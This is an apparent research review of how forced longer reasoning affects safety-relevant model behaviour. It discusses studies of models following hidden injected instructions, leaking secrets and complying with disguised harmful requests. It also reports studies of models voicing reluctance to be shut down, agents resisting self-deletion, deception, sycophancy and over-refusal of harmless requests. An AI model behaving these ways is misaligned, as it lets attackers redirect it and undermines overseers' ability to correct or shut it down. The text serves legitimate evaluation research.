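Few researchers have measured alignment-relevant behavior while forcing a model to reason longer. Most of their results concern refusals of harmful requests. The rest cover hidden instructions, secrets, stated attitudes to shutdown and admissions of ignorance. Some results seem to contradict each other, often because one team scored the final answer and another scored the reasoning trace, or because a single curve mixes shortened traces with lengthened ones.

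### Hidden instructions, secrets and harmful requests

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these tests, on 12 open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters, in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They held every trace to a set budget, between 100 and 16,000 tokens, by extending it with "Wait" or cutting it off.

In one test, the model had to carry out a task on a text that contained an unrelated instruction, and the prompt told it to ignore any such instruction. In another, it had to protect a secret in its system prompt. A third test used 450 harmful requests, and another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

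With larger reasoning budgets, models ignored more hidden instructions and kept more secrets in their final answers. As QwQ-32B's budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of hidden instructions it ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%, and the share of secrets it kept rose from about 60% to about 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

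Wu and colleagues attribute the improvements to the prompts, which stated what the model should ignore or protect. More thinking gave the model more opportunity to notice and apply those rules. The harmful requests came with no such rules, and the researchers suggest that many of them are too ambiguous for extra reasoning to resolve.

### Splitting the curve at natural length

At small budgets the software cut traces off, so a model with 100 tokens may not have reached the rule about hidden instructions before it had to answer. The rise from 35% to 75% therefore doesn't show that forced continuation makes a model more robust.

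At 16,000 tokens, by contrast, the software probably extended almost every trace. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) let four open models think for up to 16,384 tokens about harmful and harmless requests, and at most 0.88% of the traces reached that limit. Wu and colleagues also tested two of these models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning, among their 12, though with different prompts.

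Let N be the length at which a model first tries to stop, and let R(B) be the share of good answers at budget B. Then

R(B) = P(N > B) · R_cut(B) + P(N ≤ B) · R_forced(B)

where R_cut is the share of good answers among traces that the software cut off and R_forced is the share among those it extended. Only the second term says anything about forcing.

Suppose every trace would naturally end at 800 tokens. If a model ignores 35% of hidden instructions at 100 tokens, 74% at 800 and 75% at 16,000, nearly all of the improvement comes from letting it finish its reasoning. If the figures are 35%, 50% and 75%, most of the improvement comes from forcing it to continue. Both cases have the same endpoints, and Wu and colleagues don't report natural lengths, so readers can't tell which is closer to the truth.

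An experimenter could settle this by running each prompt once without a budget, recording where the model stops, and plotting results against multiples of that length. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* includes unforced runs in its auction experiments. It calls forcing "a measurement device" and treats the unforced result as the one relevant to deployment.

Two other features of the procedure make even the forced part of the curve hard to interpret. Every run ends with an imposed stop, which can interrupt the model before it resolves a doubt, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment with planted corrections. The software also used a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. This discourages the copying that forcing often causes, but it may lead to unusual wording in long traces.

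The experiment passes few of the previous section's checks for whether forced reasoning can substitute for naturally long reasoning. It lacks an arm that blocks the stop without inserting a word, an arm that inserts a neutral string, and naturally long traces on the same prompts. It does support the practical conclusion that a very tight thinking limit leaves models more exposed to hidden instructions.

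### When one event anywhere in the trace counts

Wu and colleagues also scored the reasoning traces, counting a failure if the forbidden content appeared anywhere in them. By this measure, robustness fell as budgets grew, a pattern they call an inverse scaling law. For the 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation, robustness dropped from about 90% to below 20% on hidden instructions and by roughly 60% on secrets. On harmful requests, the models' scores dropped by 20% to 40%.

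Much of such a decline follows from arithmetic. If each token carries the same small risk p of containing the forbidden content, the chance of at least one occurrence in L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.0001, that chance is 1% at 100 tokens, 9.5% at 1,000 and 80% at 16,000, even though the model's tendency to produce the content at any given point stays the same. Wu and colleagues use this argument to explain why they expected the decline, but it also means the decline is not evidence that longer thinking corrupts the model.

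The results of one of their experiments fit a constant risk per token well. They told models that they could call software tools while reasoning, then counted the unsafe calls prompted by a hidden instruction. Phi-4-reasoning avoided such calls in 100% of cases with 100 reasoning tokens and in about 87% with 8,000. A constant risk of one unsafe call per 57,000 tokens would give 99.8% and 87%.

The hidden-instruction result for the R1 distillation implies that the risk of failure per token fell after the first 100 tokens, to roughly a tenth of its earlier level on average. About 10% of traces failed in those first 100 tokens. At that rate, practically none would have survived to 16,000 tokens, but somewhat under 20% did. Either the risk was greatest near the start, when models tend to go over the prompt, or the most vulnerable prompts failed early and left the safer ones. Neither explanation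 suggests that the model became more inclined to fail as it went on.

Whether the cumulative count matters depends on the harm. If outsiders can read the trace, a secret leaks even if it appears only once. An unsafe tool call can also cause damage during the reasoning. But a model that mentions and interprets a hidden instruction, then ignores it, has behaved correctly, even though a trace-level score may count this as a failure. Wu and colleagues similarly note that someone who plants an instruction usually cares about the final output.

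An experimenter can test whether forcing changes the model's disposition by comparing how often the behavior occurs per 1,000 tokens in stretches of equal length before and after the point where the model would first have stopped. A constant rate would mean that forcing only gave the behavior more chances to occur. A higher rate after that point could come from the inserted word, the extra thinking or both, and the control arms would have to separate the two effects.

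### Less thinking and more thinking can both look safer

*SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared forced continuation with two ways of shortening thought. ZeroThink gave the model an empty thinking block, so it had to answer at once. LessThink supplied a single sentence saying that the model could answer without thinking much. MoreThink forced continuation by replacing each end-of-thinking token with "Wait" until it had made ten replacements or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens.

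The table shows the percentage of responses, generated with greedy decoding, that an automatic classifier judged safe. The first four columns of figures cover 310 direct harmful requests, and the last covers 250 requests worded to get past a model's safeguards.

| R1 distillation | ZeroThink | LessThink | Default | MoreThink | Disguised requests, default → MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 95.2 | 71.2 | 19.2 | 31.0 | 48.8 → 61.2 |
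| 7B | 99.7 | 94.2 | 36.4 | 42.2 | 49.6 → 52.0 |
| 8B | 99.7 | 98.1 | 46.6 | 61.3 | 48.8 → 52.0 |
| 14B | 99.7 | 99.4 | 42.8 | 73.2 | 54.8 → 57.6 |
| 32B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 50.5 | 76.4 | 57.2 → 58.8 |
| 70B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 55.3 | 86.9 | 67.2 → 73.6 |

On direct requests, every model was least safe when it thought for its natural length. Removing the thinking improved safety the most, but forcing the model to think longer also improved it, by 20 points on average. Because safety was lowest between these two extremes, fitting a straight line to the conditions would be meaningless.

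Jiang and colleagues suggest that the long context helps the model reflect on its reasoning and catch steps that would have led to an unsafe response. "Wait" may also have worked as a hint that the model had made a mistake. By default, these models comply with about half or more of direct harmful requests, so the word often comes just after a decision to comply, and the hint pushes the model toward refusal. In a model that refuses 95% of these requests, the word would nearly always come after a refusal. We therefore can't tell from MoreThink whether forcing would make a well-behaved model safer.

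Jiang and colleagues define a response as the trace plus the answer, but it is also unclear whether the classifier saw both in this experiment. If it did, a longer trace gave it more text to flag, which helped ZeroThink, which has no trace, and hurt MoreThink. In a separate analysis of direct requests, 63.5% of answers were safe, but only 41.1% of responses had both a safe trace and a safe answer.

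Some safe scores may also come from muddled text. Ten restarts are enough to lower most of these models' accuracy on math problems, and a model that rambles without answering would usually count as safe. Jiang and colleagues report no results for forced reasoning on harmless requests, which would have shown whether the models still answered sensibly.

In the unforced experiments, unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones, whereas under forcing the longer responses were safer. The unforced trend probably arises because refusing takes a few sentences and complying takes many, so the decision to refuse or comply determines the length. Using that trend to predict the effect of forcing would have given the wrong direction.

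The MoreThink gains are also hard to reconcile with the flat refusal rates that Wu and colleagues found, since both teams inserted "Wait" and tested the 14- and 32-billion-parameter R1 distillations. They used different requests, judges and rules for ending the trace, and any of these could explain the conflict.

### A decision that comes early

Ri and colleagues provide the best available test of how forcing affects refusals, because they separated shortened traces from lengthened ones. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful requests, most of them disguised, and 2,885 harmless requests that look suspicious. Four classifiers judged each final answer.

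To shorten the reasoning, the researchers cut each trace at a fraction of its natural length. To lengthen it, they blocked the end-of-thinking token and sampled from the remaining tokens, without inserting any words. As traces approached their natural length, most of the models complied more often with both kinds of request, but GPT-OSS-20B refused both more often. Extending the traces past their natural stopping point changed little in any of the models.

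Ri and colleagues separate the usual amount of thinking from any added thinking, and nearly all of the change in compliance comes from finishing the usual amount. A plot of token counts alone might have led readers to conclude that long thinking makes most of these models more compliant.

Their explanation is that the model decides early whether to refuse. They trained a simple classifier to predict the final decision from the model's internal activations at the first token of its thinking. Given a randomly chosen refusal and a randomly chosen compliance, the classifier gives the refusal the higher refusal score 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The text of that first token alone predicts the decision much less well.

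However, the classifier may be relying more on the request than on the model's decision whether to refuse, because Ri and colleagues used only one response per prompt and some prompts almost always lead to a refusal. A similar test for math failed when Bulut compared responses to the same problem.

A second experiment avoids this difficulty. Ri and colleagues cut traces after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If a share q of the eight are refusals, the measure

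4q(1 − q)

is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. Coin flips would average 0.875. All four models averaged below 0.2 after only a fifth of the trace, which is about what a steady 95-to-5 split would give.

This shows that a short stretch of thinking is usually enough to make the answers agree with each other, but it doesn't by itself show that they match the decision the model would have reached later. A trace could point firmly toward complying after 20% and just as firmly toward refusing at the end, and the measure would be low both times. Comparing overall rates at different lengths gives better evidence of whether early answers match later ones, and the rates do change somewhat before the natural stop.

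Expressions of doubt in the text usually made no detectable difference to the answer either. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained a switch between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 answers before and 100 after each switch and found that 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the answer.

If a model settles on a refusal early, added thinking will mostly elaborate on it. Forced continuation should then have little effect on average, but the average can hide a large effect on prompts where the model is undecided. If the model is undecided on one prompt in ten, and forcing lowers the refusal rate by 20 points on those prompts alone, the overall rate falls by only 2 points. An evaluator can find these prompts beforehand by sampling several unforced answers to every prompt and noting where the model only sometimes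 refuses, then report their forced results separately.

Inserting a reminder about harm changed refusal rates more than extra length did. Ri and colleagues also tested SafeRemind, a published defense that interrupts the reasoning up to three times with a "Wait" and a question about whether the request involves harmful content. It reduced Olmo's compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 32.5%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 21.2% to 44.9%. The reminder is far more explicit than a bare "Wait", and it doesn't override the model's stop. Still, the result shows that these refusal rates could change, so resistance to any intervention can't fully explain the small effect of blocking the stop.

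The comparison with MoreThink is less clear. Jiang and colleagues inserted "Wait" and saw large gains in safety, while Ri and colleagues inserted nothing and saw little change. The kind of request may explain this difference as much as the word does. Of Ri and colleagues' 2,500 harmful requests, 2,000 came from the same collection as the disguised requests in the SAFECHAIN table. On those disguised requests, MoreThink gained only 1.6 to 3.2 points in four of the six models, no more than the sampling error of about 3 points.

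By the earlier standards, the experiment by Ri and colleagues passes the checks for inserted text and for natural length, and it includes harmless requests, which help distinguish better judgment from general caution. It does not compare the forced traces with naturally long ones on the same prompts. Ri and colleagues also plot the forced results without describing what the models wrote after being prevented from stopping. If the models only restated their decisions, the result provides little evidence about traces that are long because the model is still undecided.

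### Stated willingness to be shut down

The best-known result on self-preservation and reasoning length comes from instructed budgets. Gema and colleagues gave their nine models 15 sets of questions about risks from advanced AI, including a set of 953 about survival. In a typical survival question, the developers have built a better assistant and plan to unplug the model, which must choose whether or not it is okay with that.

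As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at 71% to 72% for DeepSeek R1. Results on most of the other question sets were flat or noisy for most models.

Gema and colleagues focused on the survival questions because the trends there were clear, so selection may have exaggerated the results. With nine models and 15 sets of questions, a few apparent trends will arise by chance. If each question counts as one independent draw, Sonnet 4's drop is nearly six standard errors, far too large to attribute to such selection, but o3's rise is only about two, which chance could explain.

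Random answering is also an unlikely explanation for the drop. On a question with two options, randomness that affects all questions equally pulls the acceptance rate toward 50%. Sonnet 4's rate fell from above 50% to slightly below it, and o3's rate moved away from 50%.

The content of the answers also changed with the reasoning budget. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it acknowledged a preference for continuing but discussed the decision in practical terms, such as whether the system was still useful. With 16,384 tokens, it wrote about reluctance and concern in more emotional language, and often questioned whether these preferences were real or simulated.

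Longer reflection may have caused this drop, but the prompt's instruction to use all of the thinking tokens contributed to it. A model that has to write thousands of tokens about how it feels may write more about feelings. Part of the drop may also come from switching thinking on at all. Gema and colleagues show no results for these questions by natural reasoning length, the comparison that was so informative on their puzzles.

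Because the model could still stop by itself, the experiment doesn't show what forced continuation would do. A forced "Wait" would cast doubt on whichever answer the model had just given. If the model initially accepted 90% of the time and the doubt made it equally likely to reverse either answer, more acceptances than refusals would change, and the falling acceptance rate would look like growing self-preservation. Evaluators should therefore report how often each starting answer changes, as well as the overall acceptance rate.

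### Wrong facts and "I don't know"

Admitting ignorance is a modest form of honesty, and it has been measured under actual forced continuation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on three sets of factual questions without access to outside sources. Most of the models were told to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". The study counts wrong answers as hallucinations, but not abstentions.

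For nine models, they changed an effort setting or a thinking budget. For the other five (three R1 distillations and two Qwen3 models), they inserted "Wait" 0, 2, 4, 8 or 12 times. The runs with no insertions end where the models naturally stop, so every run with insertions continues past that point and none is truncated.

Forcing brought no consistent gain in accuracy, and it clearly reduced hallucinations in only one of the five models, the 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, that model's hallucination rate fell by more than 12 points as its average trace grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens. Of the SimpleQA questions where a wrong answer disappeared after two insertions, the model abstained on 88.8% rather than answering correctly.

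Higher effort settings often had the opposite effect. GPT-OSS-20B's hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose by 25 points between low and high effort, and 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. Zhao and colleagues separate the two factors involved:

hallucination rate = share of questions answered × share of those answers that are wrong

If a model answers 40% of questions and gets three quarters of those wrong, its rate of wrong answers across all questions is 30%. If it answers 60% with the same share wrong, the rate rises to 45%, though its knowledge has not changed.

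The two methods were applied to different models, and four of the five models forced to continue with "Wait" didn't become clearly more cautious. The results therefore don't establish that "Wait" makes models cautious while higher effort makes them bold. The hint explanation would predict more caution after "Wait", since doubt about an answer is a reason to withhold it. Researchers could test this by applying both methods to GPT-OSS-20B, which has public weights.

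Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why accuracy hardly improves. Let A be the true answer to a question c, p̂ the trained model and R̂ its final response after any amount of thinking. For facts that can't be worked out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday, they show that

I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Thinking can't produce information that the model doesn't hold. This limits accuracy but places no limit on the model's willingness to guess, which is the part that matters for honesty. When GPT-5 mini could use a search tool, more thinking did bring in new information. On questions that require difficult searches, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0%, and hallucinations fell from 16.6% to 8.0%.

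Their evidence that longer reasoning entrenches early mistakes is weaker. In GPT-OSS-20B's wrong responses on SimpleQA, the final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. They describe this as appearing earlier, but the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably came later in tokens. The model then repeated it at length.

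### Deception, sycophancy and resistance to shutdown

A brief literature search in December 2026 found no study that measured deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or self-preservation under forced continuation, though such studies may exist. The closest work is the blackmail experiment by Macar and colleagues, which didn't make the model continue after it tried to stop reasoning.

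Research on these behaviors suggests what tests of forced reasoning would have to control for. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning made several families of models more honest when honesty had a downside. It also found that rewording the prompt, resampling the output or adding noise to the model's activations changed deceptive answers more easily than honest ones.

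A forced "Wait" disturbs the model as well as making it reason for longer. If deception became rarer, the disturbance alone might be the cause, and any other disturbance might have the same effect. An experimenter could check this by rewording the prompt in a separate arm and comparing the two reductions in deception.

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) measures sycophancy by how often a model's answer matches an option that a cue in the prompt favors, with and without reasoning. It reports that reasoning reduces sycophancy in final decisions but can also mask it. Because the comparison is between reasoning and no reasoning, it can't predict what happens when a trace goes from 2,000 tokens to 20,000.

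The wording of social pressure also has a large effect. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, a user's flat statement produced sycophantic answers 57.9% of the time on average, compared with 39.8% for appeals to what other people think. Given differences this large, an experiment that tested only "Wait" would provide little evidence about the effect of length. The study scores the reasoning and the answer separately, which would be just as useful in an experiment that forces longer reasoning.

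Resistance to shutdown is also hard to interpret, because an agent can have motives other than self-preservation. *SurvAIval* (2026) tests agents that use tools over many turns, including a coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory. The agent resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when its memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Longer thinking might raise the resistance rate simply because it gives the agent more time to notice the clinic's notes.

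Counting the motives that agents mention would bring back the per-token problem. Agents in *SurvAIval* cited their own fate in 37% of the episodes where they resisted. Doubling the length of their reasoning could raise that figure even if they cared no more about their survival, since one mention is enough. A forced-continuation study would do better to score the agent's final action, and to run the same scenario with an ordinary program facing deletion instead of the agent. In *SurvAIval*, agents protected such a program at least as often as they protected themselves.
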